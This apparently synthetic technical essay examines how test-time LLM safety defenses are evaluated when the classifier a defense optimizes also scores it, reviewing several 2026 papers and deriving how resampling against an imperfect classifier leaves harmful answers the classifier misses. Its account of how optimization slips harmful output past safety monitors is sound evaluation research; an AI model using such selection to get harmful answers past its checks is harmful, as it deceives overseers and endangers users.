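# Evaluating safety defenses that are scored by the classifier they optimize

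## How a defense comes to be scored by its own target

Language models sometimes write harmful text, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such material, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. A *test-time defense* is meant to make answers safer while the model is producing them, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Many of these defenses use a safety classifier, a second model that estimates how harmful a piece of text is. The defense changes the answer until this *in-loop classifier* gives it a good enough score. A commercial moderation service or a reward model can also serve as the in-loop classifier.

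Anyone who publishes such a defense needs an *evaluator* to measure it: a classifier, a prompted language model or a group of people that decides which answers are harmful. The most readily available evaluator is the classifier already in the loop. If it is used, a low reported harm rate can mean that the defense prevented harm or that it found harmful answers that the classifier misses, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. *Evaluator overlap* means that the in-loop classifier and the evaluator are the same or, in milder cases, that one was used to build the other.

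### What a safety benchmark measures

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide a safety evaluation into three stages. Researchers assemble a set of prompts, run an attack or a plain request against the model, and have an evaluator judge the answers. The share of answers judged harmful is the *measured harm rate*, which papers usually call the attack success rate when the prompts are attacks. The attack success rate is the field's standard metric. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 66 of the 76 papers they reviewed on probing language models for harmful output reported it. To decide what counted as a success, 39 of the 76 used a named classifier, 35 a prompted language model, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, often in combination.

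Those evaluators can disagree about a single answer. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, asked for fake news, answers with a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, plainly a joke, and adds that the story is untrue. A refusal-phrase list counts this as a successful attack because the answer contains no refusal. Classifiers disagree depending on whether their categories include misinformation, and a human reader may well judge the headline harmless. Even one evaluator can give different verdicts on the same answer. *SoK* (2025) tested the classifier that comes with *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark, and reports that its verdicts on the same saved answers shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it received the original harmful request or the disguised version that the attack had sent.

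The *true harm rate* is the share of answers that are harmful by the standard the evaluator stands in for, usually careful human judgment. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the evaluator as a function J and the standard as an "oracle" s. Researchers want to draw conclusions about s, but they rarely have access to it, so they run J instead.

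Harm rates also depend on whether they are measured per answer or per prompt over many answers. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 tries. We therefore learn little about safety by comparing one kind of rate with the other.

### What a classifier returns, and four ways to use it

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical classifier. For each text, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no mark for each of 13 harm categories, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes.

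Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. For one set of answers that a language model had rated for harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a harm rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5. Classifiers that score an answer while the model is still writing it also need a rule for combining scores, because they produce a probability at every token (a word or piece of a word). *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains that a threshold on single tokens is triggered by isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot catch a short harmful answer.

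There may be no threshold that suits everyone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching the largest version from strict to loose mode lowered its accuracy score (F1, out of 100) from 91.4 to 76.0 on one public set of prompts and raised it from 68.9 to 82.8 on another, because the people who labeled the two sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

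Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful answers that the classifier labels safe, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe answers that it flags.

A test-time defense can use such a classifier in four ways. The simplest is to filter and refuse, where the defense runs the classifier once on the finished answer and sends the user a refusal if the answer fails. A defense can also resample, discarding each failed answer and asking the model again until an answer passes or the budget runs out. The user then gets an ordinary answer from the model, drawn from those the classifier accepts.

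The third is *best-of-N*, a defense that draws N answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. Developers often combine it with a filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a pipeline in which a safety model discards candidates that score below a threshold and a reward model ranks the rest for quality. If no candidate survives, the system returns nothing. Picking the highest of several noisy scores leads to the *winner's curse*, in which the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests because luck helped raise that score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes the proxy reward used to select an answer from the true reward used to measure the result.

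Finally, a defense can steer the answer as the model writes it. In *CARE* (2025), a guard model monitors the text. When it detects something unsafe, the system rolls back and the language model writes a short critique of its own answer to guide the next attempt. The Qwen Team ran CARE with its own streaming classifier, a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. *SentGuard* (2026) notes that checking every token allows the fastest reaction but requires one query per token, often on half-finished thoughts, while checking the whole answer gives full context too late to intervene. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence.

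### Degrees of evaluator overlap

Overlap comes in several strengths, listed here from the most direct to the least:

- The evaluator is the classifier that the defense queried on the very answer being scored. In the method of Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, OpenAI's moderation service supplies the objective, the stopping rule and the reported score.
- The evaluator labeled the training data for a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, and the probe runs in the loop. The Qwen Team's streaming classifier learned from labels that its full-text classifier had helped to make, so using the full-text version to score a defense built on the streaming one would be overlap of this kind.
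- The evaluator chose the settings. A team tries six thresholds for its defense, keeps the one that leaves the fewest flagged answers, and reports that count.
- The evaluator is a different classifier from the same family, or one that learned from the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study whose authors picked the highest-scoring of 392 answers per prompt with a scorer trained in the same way as their judge, on other data from the same distribution.

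The only experiment on that jailbreak study suggests that the last arrangement can still distort results more than slightly. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the study on two Llama 2 models with 100 prompts, and selecting answers with the sibling scorer gave a success rate only modestly lower than selecting with the judge itself. That study looked for harmful answers and a defense looks for harmless ones, but the selection works the same way. The similar success rates could also arise because both scorers are accurate and therefore agree.

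An *independent judge* is an evaluator that had no part in generating, selecting, training or tuning what it scores. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses an external classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the safety of its outputs. This procedural independence does not guarantee that the judge's errors differ from those of the classifier that the defense optimizes. If both miss the same kind of harm, the judge's score adds little.

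Evaluations are often only partly independent of the classifier that a defense optimizes. To avoid what it called "metric hack", the Qwen Team used two other judges to score the models and defenses built on its classifier. One was WildGuard, a classifier from outside the project. The other was a large Qwen model, which was not fully independent because Qwen models had labeled much of the classifier's training data.

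### The sampling gap and the validity gap

Suppose a publisher estimates the number of typing errors in a 400-page book by running a spell checker over 20 pages. The estimate could be too low because those 20 pages happen to have fewer errors than the rest. It could also be too low because a spell checker accepts "form" where the author meant "from", whichever pages it checks.

The *sampling gap* is the difference between a defense's score on the test prompts and the score the same evaluator would give it across all the prompts it will meet. Safety benchmarks are small enough for this gap to matter. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve that range.

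However, more prompts help only if they suit the evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests on political activities in a published set of supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The sampling gap also grows when developers keep adjusting a method to the same prompts. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, in which later analyses of a dataset depend on the results of earlier ones. The usual protection is a *holdout set*, data that the developers use only to check results.

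The *validity gap* lies between the evaluator's score and actual harm. If the evaluator's error rates are the same across all the answers it scores, its expected size follows from an identity that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

measured harm rate = (1 − miss rate) × true harm rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true harm rate)

In one example, two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge misses harmful answers more often than it raises false alarms on one system, and does the reverse on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Testing more prompts would not reveal that the systems are equally dangerous.

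Now suppose the author corrects the manuscript with the spell checker until it flags no words, and the publisher counts the errors with the same spell checker. The count is zero on the 20 pages checked and would be zero on all 400, so there is no sampling gap. But every "form" typed for "from" is still in the book, because the spell checker accepts both words. A test-time defense is like that author because it queries the classifier afresh on each new prompt. Testing it on new prompts therefore does not reduce the validity gap, however carefully the researchers held those prompts back.

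Beyer and colleagues point out that a defense can change a model's answers so much that they no longer resemble the judge's training data. Error rates measured on ordinary answers may therefore not apply to defended ones.

### The case for reporting the target's score

The in-loop score still has some value. If a classifier is accurate, answers that satisfy it are less harmful, and the theory of best-of-N offers some support for this approach. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that drawing more samples leads to the optimal answer if the reward and cost models are accurate and the model can produce such an answer, though the guarantee may fail once the reward and cost models err. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) goes further and shows that properly tuned best-of-N is optimal under minimal conditions on the quality of the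 models involved. However, that result is for win rate, which measures how often an answer beats a rival in a pairwise comparison and is quite different from a harm rate.

The score is also a legitimate way to check whether the optimization works. If a defense is designed to lower the score and doesn't, it has a fault that readers should know about.

Some evidence suggests that satisfying one classifier can also prevent harm that other judges recognize. When the Qwen Team used its streaming classifier to steer a small Qwen model through CARE, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% as scored by the related Qwen judge, and from 64.7% to 95.7% as scored by WildGuard, which had no role in the loop. The classifier still has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on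 average, they were only slightly better than chance on adversarial material.

When the same classifier is used in a defense and to score it, the score can overstate a real improvement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Before any defense, it flags 180 harmful answers and 40 harmless ones, for a measured harm rate of 22%. A filter then replaces all 220 with refusals. If the same classifier scores the result and flags none of the refusals, the measured rate falls to zero, although 20 harmful answers remain. The measured drop is 22 percentage points, while the true drop is 18, from 20% to 2%.

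Most of that gain is real, so what matters in an overlapping evaluation is how much it overstates the gain. A single filter is a mild case because it checks only one answer per prompt. A defense that tries dozens of candidates has dozens of chances to find and return an unsafe answer that the classifier misses.

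## Published defenses and what scored them

Each paper on a test-time defense can be read as a case report on what the team put in the loop, what it used as the evaluator, and how far the reported numbers depend on that choice.

### Test-Time Safety Alignment

The overlap is most direct in Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA), which Saglam and Kalogerias published in April 2026. A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes its answer from those numbers. TSA adjusts the embeddings, without changing the words of the prompt, until the model's answer gets a low harm score from OpenAI's moderation service. The adjustments were small enough that the researchers recovered the original prompt every time they converted the adjusted embeddings back into tokens.

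TSA minimizes the highest of the service's 13 category scores. Write X for the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) for the highest category score of the answer that the model gives to them. To lower Φ efficiently, TSA needs its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, but the moderation service returns only scores. TSA therefore estimates the gradient by trial. It adds random noise U to the embeddings, generates an answer, sends that answer to the service and records how much the score changed. It does this for N = 8 noise samples and averages the results:

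g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Here μ sets the size of the noise. Noise that raised the score gets a positive weight, so a step opposite to g should lower the score. TSA rescales g to length 1, takes a step of fixed size, and pulls the embeddings back if they now point too far away from the original ones. It then generates a new answer and repeats the process until an answer's highest category score is below 0.1, for at most ten rounds. Each full round takes nine queries to the service. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the 0.1 threshold as common practice among developers who use the service, citing a post on the blogging site DEV Community.

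They tested TSA on five models and two main sets of harmful prompts. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 harmful requests that language models had rewritten using two to seven jailbreak tactics each, and HarmBench supplied 400 plain ones. Each model answered every prompt three times, in at most 128 tokens. OpenAI's moderation service then scored the answers. These are the results for WildJailbreak:

| Model | Prompts flagged without TSA | Prompts flagged with TSA | Highest score with TSA |
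|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 0.844 |

When its search succeeds, Saglam and Kalogerias's method can guarantee a score below 0.1. They claim more than this, writing that the model remains free to engage with the prompt "with the guarantee that the content they produce will be harmless".

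### What the zeros depend on

In four of the five rows, the highest score lies between 0.098 and 0.100 because of the stopping rule. TSA keeps working on any answer that scores 0.1 or more, so each successful search ends below 0.1, and among 2,000 prompts a few will end just below it. The zeros also follow from this rule, as long as the service does not flag answers with such low scores, and nothing in the results suggests that it does. A zero is therefore a result about the search. It means that the search reached its target on every prompt within ten rounds, which the failures on Gemma show is difficult.

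A plain filter-and-refuse defense could produce the same zeros, provided the service did not flag its refusals. TSA's advantage over such a filter would have to be the quality of its answers, and there is little evidence for that. Saglam and Kalogerias ran TSA on 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks and found that moderation scores did not rise, but they note that the score does not measure whether the model complied or refused. A model that politely refused all 210 would therefore pass this test. The stopping rule gives better assurance, because TSA never alters an answer whose score starts below 0.1.

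The same rule lets through harmful answers that the service misses. If a harmful answer scores 0.05 at the first check, TSA returns it unchanged. The number of such answers is unknown because the researchers report no second judge or human check. On HarmBench, the service flagged Llama's answers to only 17 of the 400 prompts (about 4%) when no defense was used. Llama may have refused nearly all of these blunt requests, or the service may have missed some of its harmful answers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

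The 128-token cap adds to the doubt. The researchers consider it long enough because any harmful passage within it will raise the score, but an answer with a long preamble may not reach the harmful part before the cap. The service can also flag a refusal that repeats the request, so some of the 218 flagged prompts may have been answered with refusals. In those cases, TSA removed a quotation of the request.

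It is also unclear which answer received the reported score, because TSA's pseudocode returns the best embeddings it found, not an answer. The score could belong to the answer that ended the search or to a fresh one generated from the same embeddings. A fresh answer would be a better test, because the search would not have selected it for its low score. The results suggest that the reported scores belong to the answers that ended the search. The four larger models were tested on 10,440 prompts in total, and no reported score with TSA exceeded 0.100. The models chose their words with some randomness, so fresh answers would probably have exceeded 0.100 occasionally, even with scores averaged over three answers per prompt.

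The comparison with other defenses has a related weakness. Saglam and Kalogerias ran three of them on Llama with the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in ten copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers, left 122 prompts flagged. AdaSteer, which shifts the model's internal activations in directions calculated from 256 pairs of harmful and benign examples, left 85. RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings of ten copies and takes a vote on how the answer should begin, left 199. On HarmBench, AdaSteer and RESTA did worse than no defense, with 22 and 25 flagged prompts against 17.

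None of these three defenses queried the moderation service, so only TSA could check its answers against the evaluator and try again. The researchers call the comparison "apples-to-apples" because they knew of no other test-time defense that directly optimizes a continuous safety score. But a fair baseline is easy to build by letting the model resample with the same service and the same number of queries.

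Comparison with such a rival would also show how much the gradient contributes. On Llama, the results hardly changed when the researchers reduced the number of noise samples from 32 to as few as one. With a single sample, the rescaled estimate is a random direction, and the service's score determines only whether to step along it or against it. Random changes to the embeddings might do nearly as well if the service checked each attempt.

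Still, there are reasons to think TSA prevents some real harm. Llama needed only one step on average to get below the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.01, Llama's mean score fell to 0.001 in fewer than two steps. If TSA were mostly finding disguised versions of harmful answers, we might expect scores to land just below the threshold. A drop this far below it looks more like the model switching from complying to refusing.

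The researchers also ran the search in reverse to make answers more harmful, and it failed. They think safety training has surrounded ordinary prompts with a broad region in which the model refuses. If so, small changes to the embeddings lead to refusals far more easily than to subtly harmful answers. Someone could have tested this explanation in a day or two by reading Llama's answers to the 218 flagged prompts before and after the defense.

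### An earlier version with a second scorer

TSA adapts TIDE, a method from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning). TIDE runs the same kind of search on models that have had no safety training and simply continue a given text. It tries to lower the score from the Perspective API, a Jigsaw and Google service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and stops when the score falls below 0.5. The main results count a prompt as toxic if any of three continuations scores above 0.5, so the target and the metric use the same classifier and threshold.

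The researchers acknowledge that TIDE, unlike its rivals, has "access to the ground-truth oracle during optimization". They justify the threshold with a 2020 finding that it matches human ratings 88% of the time. The finding predates TIDE, so it cannot show how well the service matches human ratings on text that a search has pushed below the threshold.

The shared threshold affected the results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. TIDE cut the share of toxic prompts from 63.9% to 0.3%, while RAD, which guides each token with a learned reward model, reached 6.6% at one of its settings. By this measure, TIDE was 22 times better. But the average score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt was almost the same, at 0.156 for TIDE and 0.159 for RAD. A stronger setting of RAD had a lower average than TIDE, 0.134, yet still left 4.6% of prompts toxic. TIDE's search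 removes scores above 0.5 and then stops, so it does best on a metric that counts those scores. RAD's low scores came with less natural text, which is a real advantage for TIDE, but the 22-fold lead depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

Saglam and Kalogerias then scored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier not used in the search. For each model, they chose the RAD setting whose text was closest to TIDE's in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model. The table compares the Detoxify and Perspective scores for these settings. Each figure is the average toxicity of the worst continuation.

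| Model | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

TIDE stays ahead on all four models. Its relative lead shrinks on three, most of all on GPT-2 Large (from 25% to 6%), and grows on Qwen3-4B (from 48% to 62%). Overlap seems to have inflated TIDE's lead somewhat, though not consistently.

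The evidence for the reduction in toxicity is stronger than the evidence for the lead over RAD. According to the researchers, the two classifiers give similar scores to text from the undefended models. GPT-2 Large scored 0.591 on Perspective without the defense, so an average of 0.114 on Detoxify with it implies a large drop. However, the researchers do not report the share of toxic prompts according to Detoxify, and they collected no human ratings, so the 0.3% figure has no independent check.

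One further experiment would be the best evidence for TIDE if its description established that the reported continuations were newly sampled. The researchers made the models' word choice much more random, let TIDE base each decision on the average score of eight continuations, and reported results over 25 continuations per prompt. No prompts were counted as toxic, compared with 99.1% for the undefended GPT-2 Large. An average below 0.5 can include individual continuations that score above it. If the 25 were newly sampled, then none of about 30,000 continuations scored above 0.5, and TIDE had changed the model's general behavior on those prompts.

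Oddly, the later paper, TSA, has no second scorer, although the earlier one does. TSA deals with weapons, self-harm and crime, where an undetected error matters more than it does in a rude sentence.

### Overlap through a trained probe

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) filter tokens with a probe and score the results with a different model, but they used the scoring model to train the probe. For each token, the probe estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe if it continues with that token. The method keeps the token if the estimate meets a threshold. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 others and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimate if none does.

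To train the probe, the researchers generated 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and used Llama 3.1-8B to label every answer safe or unsafe. They later used the same model, with the same safety instructions, to score the answers that the method produced. A quirk in those instructions can therefore influence the probe and then raise the method's score. For example, the instructions treat every explicit slur as unsafe, even in an answer that condemns it. A probe trained on these labels can learn to steer away from slurs, which will improve the safety score whether or not a careful reader would consider the answers safer. Llama 3.1-8B was also one of the three models that the researchers steered, so in those runs it graded its own answers.

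This indirect overlap does not produce the zeros seen with TSA. In one set of tests, the share of answers judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on the HH-RLHF prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. The probe is an imperfect copy of the judge, so the judge still rejects some answers that the probe accepts. Einbinder and colleagues include three cases in which steering changed an answer from one the judge classified as safe to one it classified as unsafe. In one, the undefended model declined to explain Molotov cocktails, while the steered model began to describe how to make one.

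The researchers compared their method with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, using the same probe for all four. ARGS and controlled decoding use the probe's estimate to make safer tokens more likely, while CARDS uses it to accept or reject candidates. At the settings used for the figures above, controlled decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages, because every method optimized the same imperfect signal and was scored by the same imperfect judge.

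Suppose the judge flags 5% of method A's answers and 8% of method B's answers as harmful, with no false positives. If it misses half of the harmful answers from each method, the true rates are 10% and 16%. Both reported rates are far too low, but A is still safer.

The protection is only partial, because a method that follows the probe more aggressively may also produce more of the harmful answers the probe misses. If the judge misses 60% of A's harmful answers and 30% of B's, the true rates are 12.5% and about 11.4%, which reverses their order. Sharing a probe also doesn't protect the comparison with the undefended model, which never used it. The judge's errors can therefore distort the rise from 84% to 93.5% as much as the 93.5% itself.

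The researchers' main claim depends less on the safety judge. They designed the method to leave safe answers alone, and they measured how closely its answers resemble those of the undefended model with a separate text-similarity model, not the safety judge. Their method beat the others on this measure. They also prove that the method disturbs at most a chosen share of safe answers, but in practice "safe" there means labeled safe by Llama.

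Of the four papers examined here, only this one compares its evaluator with human judgment. The researchers repeatedly revised the judge's instructions after reading its verdicts, and then agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). This comparison is useful, but it isn't a sufficient check on the defense. The researchers were the raters, and they don't report whether the examples were new to them or whether any came from a steered model. They also don't divide the 24 disagreements into missed harms and false alarms. After steering, the judge labels only 6.5% to 7.5% of answers harmful, which is less than its 8.6% rate of disagreement with the researchers. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the 280 examples were a balanced sample, but errors of that size could easily be larger than the remaining rate of harmful answers.

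### A defense with an outside judge

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (June 2026) uses a general-purpose reward model in the loop and Llama Guard 3 as the outside judge. Its method, GGRO, finds points where the language model's next-token prediction is very uncertain. At each one, it uses the reward model's gradient to choose a "nudging" token, and the language model continues from there. GGRO repeats this up to eight times and keeps the passage with the highest reward.

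The test is hard because the model must begin its answer to each harmful request, taken from the HEx-PHI dataset, with "Sure, I can help with that." Llama Guard 3 classified 54.0% of the undefended Llama 3.1-8B's answers as harmful, compared with 26.2% with GGRO. The rate was 34.3% for Best-of-N with 64 candidates and the same reward model, 35.6% for CARDS, and 42.2% for SEA, which uses reward gradients to alter the model's token scores directly.

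A quarter of the answers were still harmful in an evaluation where the defense had no access to the judge's scores while generating answers. We can't attribute the whole contrast with TSA's zeros to the choice of judge, because the attacks differ and GGRO's reward model rates general quality rather than safety specifically. But scoring with an outside judge can at least reveal that a defense falls short. On a smaller Llama model with a weaker reward model, GGRO only lowered the rate from 67.8% to 59.4%, and rejection sampling, which discards answers with low rewards, left it at 68.6%.

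The researchers also checked for excessive refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases in answers to harmless questions. GGRO refused 3.6% of these questions, compared with 6.0% for the undefended model and 0.4% for best-of-N, so the drop in harmful answers did not come from a general increase in refusals.

Even here, the separation is not perfect. The researchers tried seven values for the uncertainty threshold on the first 100 HEx-PHI prompts and chose 1.5 as the best balance between safety and speed. If the main results came after that choice, the defense was tuned partly on scores from Llama Guard 3, which later evaluated it. The effect is probably tiny, since all the tested values from 0.5 to 1.5 gave harm rates of 25% or 26%.

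The use of a single model family may matter more, because the language model, reward model and judge in the main test are all Llama models and could have similar blind spots. An additional test replaced the first two with Qwen models and kept Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The harm rate fell from 25% to 11% with GGRO and to 14% with best-of-N. This supports the claim that GGRO reduces harm, but its lead over best-of-N is only three answers in a single run of 100 prompts. No human raters checked any of these verdicts.

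### Eleven evaluations side by side

The table lists the four defenses above and six methods from 2025 that the same papers tested as rivals. Among the six, SASA steers a model away from toxic text using a boundary learned from the model's own internal representations, and DARWIN searches a tree of partial answers for those with high rewards. Each rival's row describes the test in the paper named, which may differ from the test in the method's original publication. The table is a selection from four papers, so it cannot be used to estimate how common overlap is.

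| Defense | Tested by | In the loop | Evaluator of harm | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA (2026) | Saglam and Kalogerias | OpenAI moderation | OpenAI moderation | None |
| SmoothLLM (2025) | Saglam and Kalogerias | Phrase matching | OpenAI moderation | None |
| AdaSteer (2025) | Saglam and Kalogerias | Directions from 256 example pairs | OpenAI moderation | None |
| TIDE (2026) | Saglam and Kalogerias | Perspective | Perspective, plus Detoxify for average toxicity | None |
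| SASA (2025) | Saglam and Kalogerias | Boundary in the model's own representations | Perspective | None |
| Value-filtered decoding (2026) | Einbinder and colleagues | Probe trained on Llama 3.1-8B labels | Llama 3.1-8B | Researchers compared the judge with their own labels on 280 examples |
| CARDS (2025) | Einbinder and colleagues | The same probe | Llama 3.1-8B | The same 280 examples |
| CARDS (2025) | *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* | Skywork reward model | Llama Guard 3 | None |
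| SEA (2025) | *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* | Skywork reward model | Llama Guard 3 | None |
| DARWIN (2025) | *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* | Skywork reward model | Llama Guard 3 | None |
| GGRO (2026) | *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* | Skywork reward model | Llama Guard 3 | None |

CARDS appears twice, once with evaluator overlap and once without. Overlap is a property of the evaluation, so another team can often remove it by rescoring the same answers with a different evaluator.

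The table compares TSA, SmoothLLM and AdaSteer by how many prompts OpenAI's moderation service flags, but only TSA optimizes that service's score. The 122 flagged prompts for SmoothLLM and 85 for AdaSteer are therefore ordinary measurements, while TSA's zero is largely a product of its stopping rule. A reader who compares these counts will overestimate TSA's advantage, even if TSA is the best of the three.

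## What selection against an imperfect classifier does to the score

TSA's zeros follow from its stopping rule, so they don't measure how many harmful answers got past the moderation service. A short calculation gives that number for a simpler defense that resamples until an answer passes.

### The harm left after resampling

Suppose each answer that a model draws for some prompt is harmful with probability p, and the in-loop classifier has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. A draw is harmful and passes with probability pm. It is harmless and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The defense discards everything else, so the harmful share of the answers that reach users is

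true harm rate = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The measured harm rate, if the same classifier supplies it, is again zero.

Take a fairly good classifier with m = 0.15 and f = 0.05. If 30% of the model's answers are harmful, 4.5% of all draws are harmful and pass, while 66.5% are harmless and pass. The true rate after resampling is 4.5/71, or 6.3%. Harm has fallen by 79%, and the evaluation reports a fall of 100%. The same classifier does much worse on prompts where the model fails more often:

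| Harmful before the defense | Measured before | Measured after | True harm after | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 0% | 1.7% | 83% |
| 30% | 29% | 0% | 6.3% | 79% |
| 50% | 45% | 0% | 13.6% | 73% |
| 90% | 77% | 0% | 58.7% | 35% |
| 99% | 84% | 0% | 94.0% | 5% |

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for math problems, with "correct" in place of "harmless". They drew 1,000 answers to each of a few problems and found that the formula closely predicted the accuracy of resampling. They used the same answers to estimate the error rates and simulate the defense, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is a more practical test. It paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers and let each solver retry until the verifier accepted an answer. Gains predicted from a single round of verification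 tracked the measured gains much better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited retries.

With a limited number of retries, the defense has to do something when every draw fails. If it refuses, a result from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, applies. Write s for the chance that a single draw passes, which is the denominator of the formula above. Iyengar's expression, restated for harm, gives the chance that a user receives a harmful answer within N draws:

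(pm / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With N = 1, this is the plain filter-and-refuse defense. On a prompt where 90% of answers are harmful, such a filter lets a harmful answer through 13.5% of the time. This rises to 42.8% with five draws and 54.4% with ten, because each retry gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer that the classifier misses. Over the same range, the refusal rate falls from 77% to 27% and then to 7%, while the measured harm rate stays at zero. A developer who watches only the refusal rate and the measured harm rate will conclude that more retries are better.

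### Why the prompts that fail most distort the result most

The share of the original harm that survives is the true harm rate divided by p, which equals m/s, the miss rate divided by the pass rate. When most answers are harmless, most draws pass and the share is small. When nearly all answers are harmful, almost the only draws that pass are misses, so s shrinks toward m and the share approaches 1. Resampling multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − f), about 0.16 here, whatever the prompt. This reduces 3-to-7 odds to about 0.07-to-1, but 9-to-1 odds only to about 1.4-to-1.

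*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for math: the weaker a model is on a problem, the larger the share of wrong answers among those a verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports simulations of code checked by unit tests in which the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts. This happened because models solved the easy tasks early, and wrong solutions were more likely to pass on the tasks that remained.

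Jailbreaks are designed to raise p, so the in-loop score should be most misleading on jailbreak prompts. Resampling does offer one warning sign: the average number of draws needed is 1/s, which rises from 1.4 at p = 0.30 to 4.3 at p = 0.90. Developers can measure this without labeling any answers, and they could send the prompts that need many retries to human reviewers.

The dependence on p also means that the formula has to be applied to each prompt separately, not to a benchmark's average harm rate. If 200 of 300 prompts never produce a harmful answer and the other 100 produce one 90% of the time, the average harm rate is 30%, and the formula applied to that average predicts 6.3% harm after resampling. Applied prompt by prompt, it gives 58.7% on the 100 harmful prompts and zero on the rest, or 19.6% overall. The defense therefore removes 35% of the harm, rather than the 79% calculated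 from the average.

Real prompts are often this uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark on 27% of attempts, on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Calculated from each problem's own success rate, the average chance is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

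Miss rates also vary between prompts, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose that p is 0.90 everywhere and that the 15% average miss rate comes from a classifier that misses every harmful answer on 15% of the prompts and none on the others. Resampling then removes all harm from the other 85%, and the overall rate is 13.6% instead of 58.7%. A miss rate averaged over a benchmark is therefore not enough to calculate the remaining harm, which requires error rates for each prompt, or at least for groups of similar prompts.

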